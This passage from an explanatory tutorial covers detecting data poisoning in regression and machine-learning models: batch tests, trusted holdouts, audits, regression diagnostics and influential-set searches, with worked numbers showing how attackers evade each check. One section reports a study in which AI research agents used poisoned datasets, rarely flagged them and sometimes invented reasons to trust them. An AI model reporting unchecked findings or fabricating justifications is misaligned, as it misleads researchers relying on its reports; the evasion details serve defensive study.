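Suppose five clinics each supplied 21 of the 105 records in the example, and all five bad records came from one clinic. If the analyst leaves out that clinic and fits the model to the other four, the model recovers the clean line, and its mean squared error on the omitted clinic is about 0.124. Leaving out any other clinic gives an error of only about 0.015, so the bad clinic stands out. But if each clinic had supplied one bad record, the error would be about 0.029 for every clinic, and none would stand out.

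The method therefore works best against an attacker who controls a single source, and is much weaker against someone who can register many accounts on a crowdsourcing site. It also assumes that the sources serve similar populations, since a clinic with unusually old patients can look suspicious without any tampering. Training a new model for each source can take too much computation when the data set is large or has many contributors.

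### Comparing a new batch with a reference

Batch tests measure whether new records follow the same distribution as a reference set that the team already trusts. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one variable. For every value z, it calculates the share of records at or below z in each set, F_ref(z) and F_new(z), and takes the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

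Huber's contamination model limits this gap. With F for the clean distribution and H for the distribution of the poison, a poisoning rate of ε gives

F_new − F = ε(H − F)

H and F both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed ε, apart from sampling error. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker can't create a gap of more than one percentage point, whatever values they choose. This limit also makes the poison hard to detect.

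At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when the gap D exceeds about 1.36/√N, where N is the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), for n reference records and m new ones. The five bad records produce a gap of 0.048 in x and almost the same in y, which is enough to raise an alarm only if N is at least about 800. If 1% of the records were bad, N would have to be about 18,500.

*USAD* (2026) derives a similar rule for a related problem, detecting manipulated inputs in a batch sent to a finished model. If the share of bad inputs halves, the test needs roughly four times the effective sample to be as reliable. Collecting more new records helps only up to a point, because the effective sample can never exceed the size of the reference set. With 500 reference records, the alarm level stays above 0.06 however large the new batch is.

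Banks more often use the population stability index. The analyst divides a variable into k groups and compares each group's share of the new batch, P_j, with its share of the reference data, q_j:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) ln(P_j/q_j)

By a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that these limits do not depend on the sample size or the number of groups. The index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two sets.

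With ten equal groups, the five bad records give x an index of only 0.017. Even if the attacker put all the poison in one group, the index would stay below 0.1 until the poisoning rate reached about 12.5%, and below 0.25 until it reached about 21%. In a batch of about 100 records, chance alone gives an average index of nearly 0.09, so the poison's effect can't be distinguished from random variation. In a batch of 10,000, chance would push the index above 0.0017 only 5% of the time. The same poisoning rate would give an index ten times that level, but the rule of thumb would still classify it as no substantial change.

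Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records instead of one variable at a time. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two records, usually from 0 for very different records to 1 for identical ones. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same distribution, these terms cancel on average. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the records between the two sets and recalculates the result. When a share ε of the batch is poison, the squared discrepancy is ε² times what it would be if the whole batch were poison, or about 0.2% of that value when ε is 4.8%.

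Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested both approaches on two sets of small images, which they altered with noise, rotations and other changes. Their best method applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the class probabilities from a trained classifier. It allowed for running K tests at once by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by K. When they altered 10% of the images, this method detected the change in 54% of trials with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Their best version of maximum mean discrepancy detected it in 44% of trials with 1,000 images, and they did not run it on larger samples because the calculation scales badly. They do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attackers.

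Very large samples create the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 bank customers. Few bankers would care about this difference, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear but harmless shift between the official training and test sets of a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training sixes lean slightly to the right. These tests measure changes in the data, which can be quite different from changes in the model's predictions. A team that gets frequent alarms about harmless shifts may raise its alarm threshold, making small amounts of poison even harder to detect.

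### When only the relation between variables changes

An attacker can bias a regression without changing the distribution of any single variable. Suppose someone with write access to the 100 clean records swaps the outcomes of the two records with the lowest inputs with those of the two with the highest. Four records are now wrong, a poisoning rate of 4%. Each variable still has the same set of values, so its Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap and population stability index are exactly zero. But the slope falls from 0.50 to about 0.38, or to 0.23 if the attacker swaps five pairs instead of two.

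Mohus and colleagues prove a version of this for two yes-or-no features. Let P₀₁ be the share of records in which the first feature is 0 and the second is 1, and define the other three shares in the same way. The attacker moves an amount δ between the cells of the table:

| | Second feature = 0 | Second feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature = 0 | P₀₀ + δ | P₀₁ − δ |
| First feature = 1 | P₁₀ − δ | P₁₁ + δ |

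Every row and column total stays the same, so each feature is as common as before, but the correlation between the two changes in proportion to δ. A team would have to compare pairs of variables to detect this. The same method also works with three or more variables, and the warfarin columns form 762,355 groups of three.

Conditional tests avoid checking every combination of variables by comparing how one variable behaves given all the others. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) develops such tests for sensor networks. An attacker who takes over one sensor can replay its readings from the day before, so that its own distribution looks normal. But the replayed readings won't vary with the current readings from nearby sensors, and a conditional test can detect the mismatch.

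The method assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sensors and so can't adjust the others to match the false readings. An attacker who submits whole patient records doesn't have this limit and can keep age, weight and other medicines consistent with each other. But they can't preserve the usual relation between those inputs and the dose, because that relation is what they want to change. A conditional test of the dose given the inputs could therefore detect the swapped outcomes if the team has clean records for comparison. Rabanser and colleagues compared only inputs, so their tests would miss an attack that changes only outcomes.

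### Holdout tests and cross-validation

A holdout test measures the model's error on records that were not used to fit it. Cross-validation uses every record for testing once. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after fitting it to the other four. Both methods assume that the held-back records resemble the cases the model will be used on. If the team splits the data after an attacker has poisoned it, the held-back records contain the same mixture of clean and poisoned records as the training set.

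In the five-record example, this reverses the ranking of the two lines:

| Line | Mean squared error on the contaminated pool | Mean squared error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, y = 0.258 + 0.325x | 0.0290 | 0.0134 |
| True, y = 0.2 + 0.5x | 0.0329 | 0.0100 |

The true line misses each bad record by 0.7, a squared error of 0.49, so its mean squared error on the pool is (100 × 0.0100 + 5 × 0.49)/105, or 0.0329. The poisoned line misses the bad records by only 0.583, so its mean squared error is lower, at (100 × 0.0134 + 5 × 0.340)/105, or 0.0290. The poisoned line minimises squared error on this mixture, so no other line, including the true one, can be expected to do better on test data with the same mixture. A larger test set of this kind would only make the analyst more certain, wrongly, that the poisoned line is better.

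Cross-validation does not help. If each of five folds contains 20 good records and one bad one, the analyst fits every model to 80 good records and four bad ones. The poisoning rate is still 4.8%, and each fit has a slope of about 0.325. A team that suspects a problem might use cross-validation to compare ordinary least squares with a method that resists outliers. If the resistant method finds a line close to the true one, it will get the worse score because the held-out folds also contain bad records, and the team will reject it.

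Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, shows that random contamination can also make such comparisons unreliable. In one simulation, 5% of the errors in both the training and test data came from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. As Werner added test records, the average squared error on the test data did not converge. The least-squares fit and the true coefficients seemed equally good, and at some test sizes the true coefficients did slightly worse. The results were similar with least trimmed squares, a robust estimator that ignores the records with the largest residuals, because a robust fitting method does not remove contamination from the test data.

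One remedy is to drop the test records with the largest errors, which put the true coefficients first in Werner's simulation. It would also work in the five-record example, because the bad records have the largest residuals from both lines. But the team has to guess how many records to drop, and Werner notes that many contaminated records look quite ordinary. An attacker can also choose less extreme outcomes, which does less damage but means that more of the dropped records are good ones.

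### The trusted holdout

A trusted holdout is more dependable. This is test data collected and stored so that anyone who could corrupt the training set couldn't also corrupt the test data. The hospital could have its own staff record doses for a sample of new patients and store the records where the training system can't change them. A random 20% of an existing file doesn't qualify, even if the team locks it away afterwards.

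The trusted holdout can be fairly small. On a clean record, the squared errors of the poisoned and true lines differ by 0.0034 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. With 100 trusted records, the average difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is usually enough to show that the true line fits better. With 25 records, it is only about 1.4 standard errors.

In practice, the team doesn't have the true line, so it can compare the model with its previous version or with a simple model fitted to other trusted records. It can also compare the model's errors on the pool and on trusted records. In the example, the poisoned line has an error of 0.0290 on the pool and only 0.0134 on trusted records. The unexpectedly low error on trusted records is the warning sign, because it means that the pool contains records unlike those the staff collected. An alarm set to go off when a model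 does worse on trusted data would miss it.

A trusted holdout can still be useful with a few bad records in it. In the example, the true line has the lower expected error until bad records make up about 2.2% of the holdout. Some automated defences tolerate much less. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five image-classifier defences that use a supposedly clean reference set to find poison or repair a model. One detected 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

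The holdout should be secret as well as clean. In the worst case, the attacker can read this trusted data and design poison against it. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) found that a larger trusted set can help such an attacker. Poison designed against only a few trusted records was tailored too closely to them and did less damage elsewhere. With more records, the poison raised the error on separate test data further, at least for models without a penalty on large weights.

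Cost is the main obstacle to using verified clean data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, note that image defences commonly assume between 100 and 10,000 verified clean examples, and that the cost of checking them grows in proportion to their number. A few hundred trusted records seem affordable when the organisation already measures the model's outcomes, as with drug doses. They would be much harder to obtain for a model trained on anonymous web pages.

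### Testing by subgroup

The overall error can hide a targeted attack even on clean test data. Suppose poisoning triples the mean squared error for patients over eighty, from 0.010 to 0.030, and leaves all other predictions unchanged. If those patients make up 5% of a trusted holdout of 1,000, the overall error rises only from 0.010 to 0.011. That is a little over two standard errors, which a busy team might dismiss. Among the 50 patients over eighty, the rise is about ten standard errors. The attack is easier to detect in this subgroup, despite its far fewer records, because the unaffected patients no longer dilute the effect.

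Subgroup results also help detect general attacks. In the five-record example, poisoning raises the error on clean data by about a third overall, but more than doubles it, to about 0.022, in the top tenth of the inputs.

The method has several limits:

- The team must choose the groups in advance. If it tests 100 groups at the 5% level, it can expect about five false alarms from a clean model.
- Rare groups may have too few trusted records to test. The holdout should include extra records from these groups, even though it will then no longer match the overall population.
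- Subgroup testing on contaminated data is weaker. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* reports that errors stood out for the attacked label when contaminated records made up 10% of the training set, but the signal faded with fewer of them.
- An attack on a single case affects no group large enough to test, and ordinary test data don't contain the trigger for a backdoor. Han and colleagues therefore expect overall accuracy to look normal in both cases.

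### Random audits

An audit checks individual records against independent evidence, such as the original prescription. If the poisoning rate is r and the auditor draws m records at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − r)^m

because (1 − r)^m is the chance that all m are good. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the data set is much larger than the sample. At a rate of 0.1%, auditing 1,000 records gives a 63% chance of drawing a bad one, and 2,995 records give a 95% chance. For low rates, the number needed for 95% is roughly 3/r. An audit of 3,000 records that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 0.1%, but not against lower rates.

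This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record on sight. If they recognise only a share s, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rs)^m. Zeng and colleagues measured this share for images. They recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each one a set of 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. Across 16 kinds of attack, the inspectors caught about 92% of the images with false labels alone. When the attacker had altered the images slightly but left the labels correct, they missed more than 86%, which was close to guessing. These shares imply very different audits:

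| Poisoning rate | Records needed for 95% if the auditor recognises all bad records | If they recognise 92% | If they recognise 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 62 | 68 | 448 |
| 1% | 299 | 326 | 2,139 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,267 | 21,397 |

The inspectors also flagged about 9% of the clean images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 1,000 records would contain one bad record on average, and an auditor with that error rate would raise about 91 false alarms. A hospital auditor can do better by comparing the recorded dose with the prescription, but this check won't catch false weights sent by a home scale.

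A confirmed bad record can also help the team find others. Han and colleagues built a detector that compares each training image with a small set of clean and poisoned examples that an expert has verified. On a standard set of small images, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Its performance depended more on how evenly the clean examples covered the classes than on how many there were.

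### AI agents as data checkers

Researchers increasingly use AI agents, programs that can search for and analyse data with little supervision. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) tested whether such agents would notice poisoned data. The attack altered data sets that the agents might find online and use in a statistical analysis, but left the language models inside the agents unchanged.

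The researchers chose five topics, including hiring discrimination, traffic policing and the safety of self-driving cars. For each, they made two poisoned versions of a real data set that pushed the conclusion in opposite directions. They changed existing values, added invented records or created new data, and always included a misleading description. They put one version at a time in a private repository that looked public to the agents, so no false data reached the open internet. The agents received a research question that mentioned no data set and had to find their own data. Three agents, five topics, two versions, three wordings of the question and five repeats made 450 runs.

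The agents downloaded the poisoned data in 84% of the runs. In about half of all runs, they reported poisoned findings without any caveat. They flagged a problem in 27 runs, or 6.0%, and in 23 of those they put it down to a mistake in method or reporting instead of manipulation. Counting only the runs in which an agent downloaded the poisoned data, the detection rate was still just 7.1%. The agents differed considerably:

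| Agent and model | Runs that flagged a problem | Runs with poisoned findings and no caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 62.0% |

More critical questions reduced the share of runs with poisoned conclusions from 61% to 27%, partly because some agents never downloaded the poisoned data. The questions did not reliably improve detection, and some agents invented reasons to trust the data, such as a claim that the study had been registered in advance.

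The agents in these runs had no instructions to look for tampering. In a second set of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues compared the simplest prompt with two that added instructions. The detection rate was 8.0% with the simplest prompt and 30.7% when they told the agents to act as careful, honest scientists. It reached 77.3% when they also told the agents to audit each data set by looking for credible papers that cite it, checking signs of use such as downloads, looking for statistical anomalies, comparing it with related data and considering deliberate manipulation. With the audit, every run that reported poisoned findings included a caveat. Disagreement with related data was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies.

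The results come from tables on social questions, where an agent may have weak expectations about the right answer. The poisoning was also often extensive. In the traffic data, for example, the researchers invented several years of police stops. The audit's high detection rate may therefore not extend to a few plausible records hidden in a large file. A language model scored the runs, although its scores agreed well with a researcher's on a 10% sample. In three runs, the audit resulted in advice against using a genuine data set because it contained real statistical anomalies.

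## Which statistical diagnostics point to the harmful records?

A team that suspects poisoning can look for the bad records with the diagnostics in regression software, which measure how unusual each record is or how much it changes the fit. Statisticians developed most of these diagnostics in the 1970s and 1980s to find mistakes and odd cases. They work best when there is only one bad record, but an attacker can add many.

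### Four diagnostics for single records

The usual cut-off for leverage, hᵢᵢ, is twice its average, or 2q/n, where q is the number of coefficients and n the number of records. Here q is 2 and n is 105 (a hundred clean records and five bad ones), so the cut-off is 0.038. Each bad record has a leverage of 0.033, which is too low to be flagged. The genuine record at the other end, x = 0.005, has a slightly higher leverage than any of them.

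A studentised residual divides the residual by its estimated standard deviation:

rᵢ = eᵢ / (s√(1 − hᵢᵢ)), where s² = Σeⱼ²/(n − q)

This version, also called the standardised residual, is −0.583/(0.171 × 0.983), or about −3.5, for the bad records. A second version replaces s with s₋ᵢ, the estimate from a fit without record i, so that a bad record can't inflate the estimate used to judge it. This gives −3.7. Analysts usually look at records beyond 2 or 3 in either direction, although about 5% of genuine records lie beyond 2. A Bonferroni correction for testing all 105 records raises the cut-off to about 3.6, which the bad records, at −3.7, only just exceed.

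Cook's distance combines the residual and the leverage:

Dᵢ = (rᵢ²/q) × hᵢᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ)

Each bad record has a Cook's distance of about 0.21, more than five times the common cut-off of 4/n, which is 0.038 here. An older rule flags only distances above 1, so it would miss these records.

DFBETAS measures the change in one coefficient when the analyst removes a record, in units of that coefficient's standard error:

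DFBETASᵢⱼ = (β̂ⱼ − β̂ⱼ,₋ᵢ) / (s₋ᵢ√cⱼⱼ)

where cⱼⱼ is the jth diagonal entry of (X′X)⁻¹. For the slope this is −0.030/0.052, or −0.58, well beyond the customary cut-off of 2/√n, which is 0.195. Three of the four diagnostics therefore flag all five bad records, and a team that looked at them would probably find this attack.

### How bad records hide one another

The same records look much worse from the true line. They lie 0.7 below it, and the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so they are 7 standard deviations out. The poisoned fit halves that figure in two ways. The line has moved towards the bad records, which shortens the distance from 0.70 to 0.58, and their large residuals have raised the estimated noise from 0.10 to 0.17. This is masking, and it gets stronger as the attacker adds more records at x = 1 and y = 0. The table gives average results, with cut-offs in brackets:

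| Bad records | Poisoning rate | Slope | Leverage | Studentised residual (using s₋ᵢ) | Cook's distance | DFBETAS for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.460 | 0.038 (0.040) | −6.9 | 0.64 (0.040) | −1.18 (0.20) |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.325 | 0.033 (0.038) | −3.7 | 0.21 (0.038) | −0.58 (0.20) |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.200 | 0.029 (0.036) | −2.6 | 0.091 (0.036) | −0.36 (0.19) |
| 25 | 20.0% | −0.025 | 0.020 (0.032) | −1.5 | 0.022 (0.032) | −0.16 (0.18) |

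With 25 bad records, the slope has changed sign and every bad record passes every test. Genuine records near x = 1 now lie about 0.35 above the line, as far as the bad ones lie below it. Because of the noise, roughly half of those genuine records have larger residuals than the bad ones, an effect statisticians call swamping. An analyst who deleted the records with the largest residuals would remove many that could have corrected the line.

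An attacker can also choose poisoned records that do less damage but are harder to detect. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) found in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that records optimised to do the most harm to linear classifiers were often far from genuine ones, so an outlier filter could remove them. Flipped labels did less harm to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to detect, so label flipping was the more harmful attack once the filter was in place.

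### Finding the most influential set

Deleting one record at a time misses groups of bad records because those that remain keep the fitted line close to where it was. In the attack with 25 bad records, removing one changes the slope by only 0.011. The 25 separate changes add up to 0.27, but removing all 25 records together changes the slope by 0.525.

Most data sets have too many possible groups of records to test them all. *Finding Most Influential Sets* estimates that checking every group of 10 among 100 records would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group, and that checking every group of 11 would take about four and a half years.

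Broderick and colleagues replace this search with an approximation. They give every record a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the estimate changes as each weight falls. For a slope, this influence score is (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ/S, the exact single-record formula without the division by 1 − hᵢᵢ. They sort the scores, add up the largest ones until the total is enough to change the conclusion, and then refit the model without those records. If the refit also changes the conclusion, the analyst knows for certain that removing those records overturns it. If it doesn't, removing a different set might still do so.

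They applied the method to a study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon had offered places by lottery, and researchers compared winners with losers among 23,741 survey respondents. The winners did better on all seven health measures, most with p-values well below 0.01. Removing between 0.34% and 1.22% of the respondents reversed the sign of each effect. For the number of days on which poor health did not limit usual activities, removing 11 people made the effect statistically insignificant.

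Trimming outliers did not reliably solve the problem. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, the original researchers had removed extreme spending figures for households too well off to qualify. The results for those households were still much more fragile than the results for poor households, which the trimming did not affect. Other findings that Broderick and colleagues examined held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

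The approximation can fail badly for records with extreme leverage. In a follow-up paper, *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), Huang, Burt, Broderick and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000, which pulled the slope to nearly +1. The fitted line passed so close to the added point that its residual was almost zero. Its influence score was therefore tiny, and the method selected an ordinary point for removal instead. Dividing the score by 1 − hᵢᵢ fixes this case because the added point's leverage is close to 1, so the divisor is close to zero and the score becomes much larger.

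The division does not help when several outliers mask each other. Huang and colleagues generated another 1,000 points with a downward slope and added ten in a distant cluster, which turned the overall slope positive. Adding up single-record effects, with or without the division, selected a mixture of ordinary and distant points, and removing them left the slope positive. The same thing happened in two real data sets:

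- In measurements of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells, removing 172 cells (0.26%) changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003.
- In a sample of 340 house sales, removing three houses changed the estimated value of a square foot of swimming pool from $208 to −$7.

A greedy search succeeded in all of these tests. It removes the most influential record, refits the model, recalculates every record's influence and repeats. Refitting gradually exposes records that others had masked. With 75,000 records and 50 inputs, the search took about 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the original approximation.

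Huang and colleagues looked for failures that could arise without an attacker, but they also found contrived data sets that defeat greedy search, and an attacker could build one deliberately. *Finding Most Influential Sets* gives an example with only five points, in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. A greedy search takes that point first and can't remove it later.

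That paper also offers an exact method for a single coefficient. Let x̃ᵢ be the part of the input that the other inputs don't explain, which with one input is just xᵢ − x̄. The change in the slope from removing a set of records is W/G, where W is the sum of x̃ᵢeᵢ over the removed records and G is the sum of x̃ᵢ² over those that remain. To find the set of k records with the largest change, the analyst:

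1. guesses the largest possible change, η, starting from zero;
2. gives each record the score x̃ᵢeᵢ + ηx̃ᵢ² and selects the k highest;
3. calculates W/G for that set and uses it as the new η;
4. repeats the last two steps until the set stops changing.

Each round needs only one pass through the data. The answer is exact if the x̃ᵢ values stay fixed, but a full refit recalculates them, so it gives a somewhat different change in the slope. With the sign of every eᵢ reversed, the same procedure searches for the largest change in the other direction.

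In the attack with 25 bad records, a search for the 25 records that lower the slope most would nearly always return exactly the bad ones, although none of them looked unusual alone. But the analyst would have to choose both the number of records and the direction of their effect, because a search for the 25 that raise the slope most would return only genuine records.

Even a clean data set has a most influential set. Among the 100 clean records alone, removing the five most influential would typically change the slope by about 0.04, compared with 0.175 for the five bad records. *Testing Most Influential Sets* formalizes this comparison. The analyst sets the suspicious records aside, splits the rest into blocks and finds the largest influence in each block. The analyst then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, which serve as the baseline, and calculates the probability of an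 influence as large as the one observed. The test allows for heavy-tailed inputs or residuals, which can give a few records enormous influence by chance. However, bad records left in the blocks would raise the baseline and make the suspicious set look more normal.

### Influence functions and retraining tests

Koh and Liang brought influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to machine learning in 2017. The idea is to estimate how much each training record affects the loss on chosen test cases without retraining the model. For a record z and a test case t, the estimated change in the test loss after removing z is

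(1/n) × ∇L(t)′ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that increases the loss on record z fastest. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the record's gradient into a change in the weights. The gradient at t then converts that change into a change in the test loss. If the result is large and negative, removing the record should improve the prediction for t.

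The method needs the fitted model, its derivatives and suitable test cases. If an analyst uses the training records as test cases, their gradients add up to zero at the fitted weights, so every record appears to have no effect on the total loss. Poisoned test cases from the same pool cause much the same problem, so the test cases should come from a trusted holdout.

Influence functions have the same weakness as the approximation by Broderick and colleagues, which is based on them. *Testing Most Influential Sets* notes that they systematically underestimate the effect of groups and of very influential records. In the attack with 25 bad records, they would estimate the group's effect on the slope at half its true size. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tested influence functions for choosing 500 to 5,000 training images for a small neural network. Networks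 trained on the images with the best scores did worse than networks trained on a random selection, because the scores had favoured similar images and some selections left out entire classes. This task differs from finding poison, but both depend on how records act together.

Reject On Negative Impact avoids the approximation by retraining. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in their 2008 work on spam filters. The defender trains the model with and without a record, measures both versions on test cases and discards the record if it makes the results noticeably worse. Removing one of the five bad records in the example lowers the mean squared error on clean data from 0.0134 to 0.0123. With 100 trusted records, that improvement is usually large enough to detect. When the error is measured on the contaminated pool, removing the same record raises it slightly, from 0.0290 to 0.0291, so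 the test would count the bad record as helpful.

Paudice and colleagues describe the method as effective against some attacks but very computationally demanding, since a training set of a million records would need about a million extra fits. They warn that it can overfit when there are few records and many inputs. The method is also likely to miss a record that changes the prediction for only one future patient, because that record has no effect on the test cases.

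### Comparisons with trusted or neighbouring records

Trusted-item debugging starts from a few cases whose correct outcomes are known. DUTI, a method of this kind that Zhang, Zhu and Wright proposed in 2018, searches for a small set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model agree with the trusted cases, and reports the changed records as suspects. In the five-record example, raising the bad outcomes from 0 to 0.7 would restore the true line. But raising the outcomes of five genuine records near x = 1 by 0.7 would restore it almost as well, so the search also has to check that the corrected records fit the new line.

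Han and colleagues list DUTI among the defences that need many trusted cases. They also cite results for De-Pois, which by default relies on verified data making up 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images on a standard benchmark. When that share was cut to 0.5%, De-Pois's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7.

Nearest-neighbour checks need no trusted cases. Deep k-NN, a version for images, converts each image into a list of features and finds the k training images with the most similar features. It flags the image if its label differs from the most common label among those k. Han and colleagues tested it on 50,000 images that included 500 poisoned ones with correct-looking labels. Depending on the attack, it found an average of 19 to 219 of the 500, and 46–91% of the images it flagged were clean. It still cut the success rate of the two strongest attacks from 75–100% to 20% or less. An attack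 may need most of its poisoned records to work, so a filter can stop it without finding them all.

The check fails when bad records are each other's neighbours. In the regression example, the four nearest neighbours of each bad record are the other four bad records, and their outcomes match perfectly. If the number of neighbours compared, k, is 10, six of them are genuine and the mismatch is obvious. The analyst therefore needs a k more than twice the size of any cluster of poisoned records, but when k is large, neighbours from outside a small genuine group can also outvote it.

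Local intrinsic dimensionality looks at how a record's neighbours are spaced. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, and quadruples it if they fill a plane. The rate of growth therefore gives a local dimension for the data around each record. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

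LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_max)]

They divide the average LID of a record's neighbours by the record's own LID. Poisoned records tended to have higher ratios, so the method gives records with high ratios less weight in the regression. It needs no trusted data and no estimate of the poisoning rate. They tested it on five data sets with poisoning rates of up to 20%. The following changes in mean squared error are relative to an undefended ridge regression, for two versions of the attack:

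| Data set | Inputs | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −67% to −68% |
| Radio transmissions | 111 | −4% to +0.3% |
| Loan interest rates | 88 | −9% to −12% |
| Stability of a power grid | 12 | −0.1% to −3% |
| Computer performance | 6 | −76% to −77% |

Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that the method is weaker on data with few inputs, because the local dimension can then vary only a little and the ratios of good and bad records overlap. The overlap was clear in the power-grid data, but the computer data had even fewer inputs and showed the largest improvement. The amount of damage may explain more of the difference between datasets, since the attacks had hardly raised the error on the grid and loan data and so left little to repair.

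SAGE, the detector by Han and colleagues mentioned earlier, relies on a small verified set of clean and poisoned images. They first train a neural network on a separate collection of images so that it places images of the same kind close together. They then compare every training image with the verified set, in which gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is a weighted average:

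ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images, and τ controls how much more weight the closest examples receive. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. The standard verified set had only 22 images, with two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones in total.

In the tests described earlier, which used this set, 35–51% of the images that SAGE removed were clean. On a second collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. When Han and colleagues drew the clean examples at random instead of in equal numbers from each class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisoned images to find most of the rest, and it discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

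SAGE assumes that the confirmed poisons resemble the undiscovered ones. An attacker could make the poisoned records more varied, which would probably weaken their effect, but Han and colleagues have not tested this. They tested SAGE only on images and did not measure what happens if an expert wrongly certifies a poisoned image as clean. To use it on tabular data such as patient records, a team would first need a sensible measure of similarity.

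### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a data set of a million records contains 100 bad ones, and a detector catches 95% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It flags 95 bad records and 1% of the 999,900 good ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 flagged records, only 0.9% are bad. In general, if the poisoning rate is r, the detection rate is s and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flagged records that are bad is

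rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

The same detector looks much better at the poisoning rates that researchers usually test:

| Poisoning rate | Share of flagged records that are bad |
|---|---|
| 4.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

The results for SAGE come from a poisoning rate of 1%, at which it wrongly removed about 0.5–1% of the clean images. If it removed the same share of clean images at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, well over 90% of the images it removed would be clean, even if it found every poisoned one.

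Raising the detection rate barely helps, because even if the detector caught all 100 bad records, they would make up only 1% of the flagged ones. For half the flagged records to be bad, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the list to about 190 records, 90 of them bad, but only if the two detectors made mistakes independently. Two detectors that look for unusual records will often flag the same unusual but genuine ones.

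Checking 10,094 records at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. A team with less time can check the highest-scoring records first, or look for something the flagged records share, such as a source or an upload date. If 80 of the 95 bad records came from one account, that account would stand out even in a list where almost every record is good.

### Influential records that are genuine

None of these methods measures intent. In the saltmarsh sparrow measurements that Huang and colleagues examined, removing one bird out of about 130 changed the coefficient for head length from −0.69 to 0.40. The bird might have belonged to another species, someone might have mistyped its measurements, or the record might have been correct. The regression output is the same in all three cases, so only the original notes or the bird itself could show which explanation is right.

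Records can be influential without being unusual. Broderick and colleagues simulated data from a correct linear model with normal noise and no outliers. In the noisiest data sets, removing less than 1% of the records could reverse the sign of the slope. They advise researchers to keep such results but treat them as less applicable to somewhat different populations.

Automatic deletion can remove small groups entirely. In a regression with one yes-or-no input, each member of a group of m records has a leverage of 1/m. The usual cut-off is 4/n, where n is the total number of records, so the rule flags every member of any group that makes up less than a quarter of the data. In a file of 1,400 patients, it would flag every member of a group of 349.

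Suppose 20 of those patients take a medicine that halves the warfarin dose they need, from 30 milligrams a week to 15. If a filter deletes all 20 as outliers, the model will have no evidence of the interaction and will predict 30 milligrams for the next such patient, twice the right dose. If the model's errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 15 milligrams, its overall mean squared error on new patients rises by only about 1.4%, so the usual test results would hardly show the harm. Before deleting a flagged record, the hospital should compare it with the prescription and ask whether there are other patients like this one.

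## Can a model be fitted so that undetected poison does little harm?

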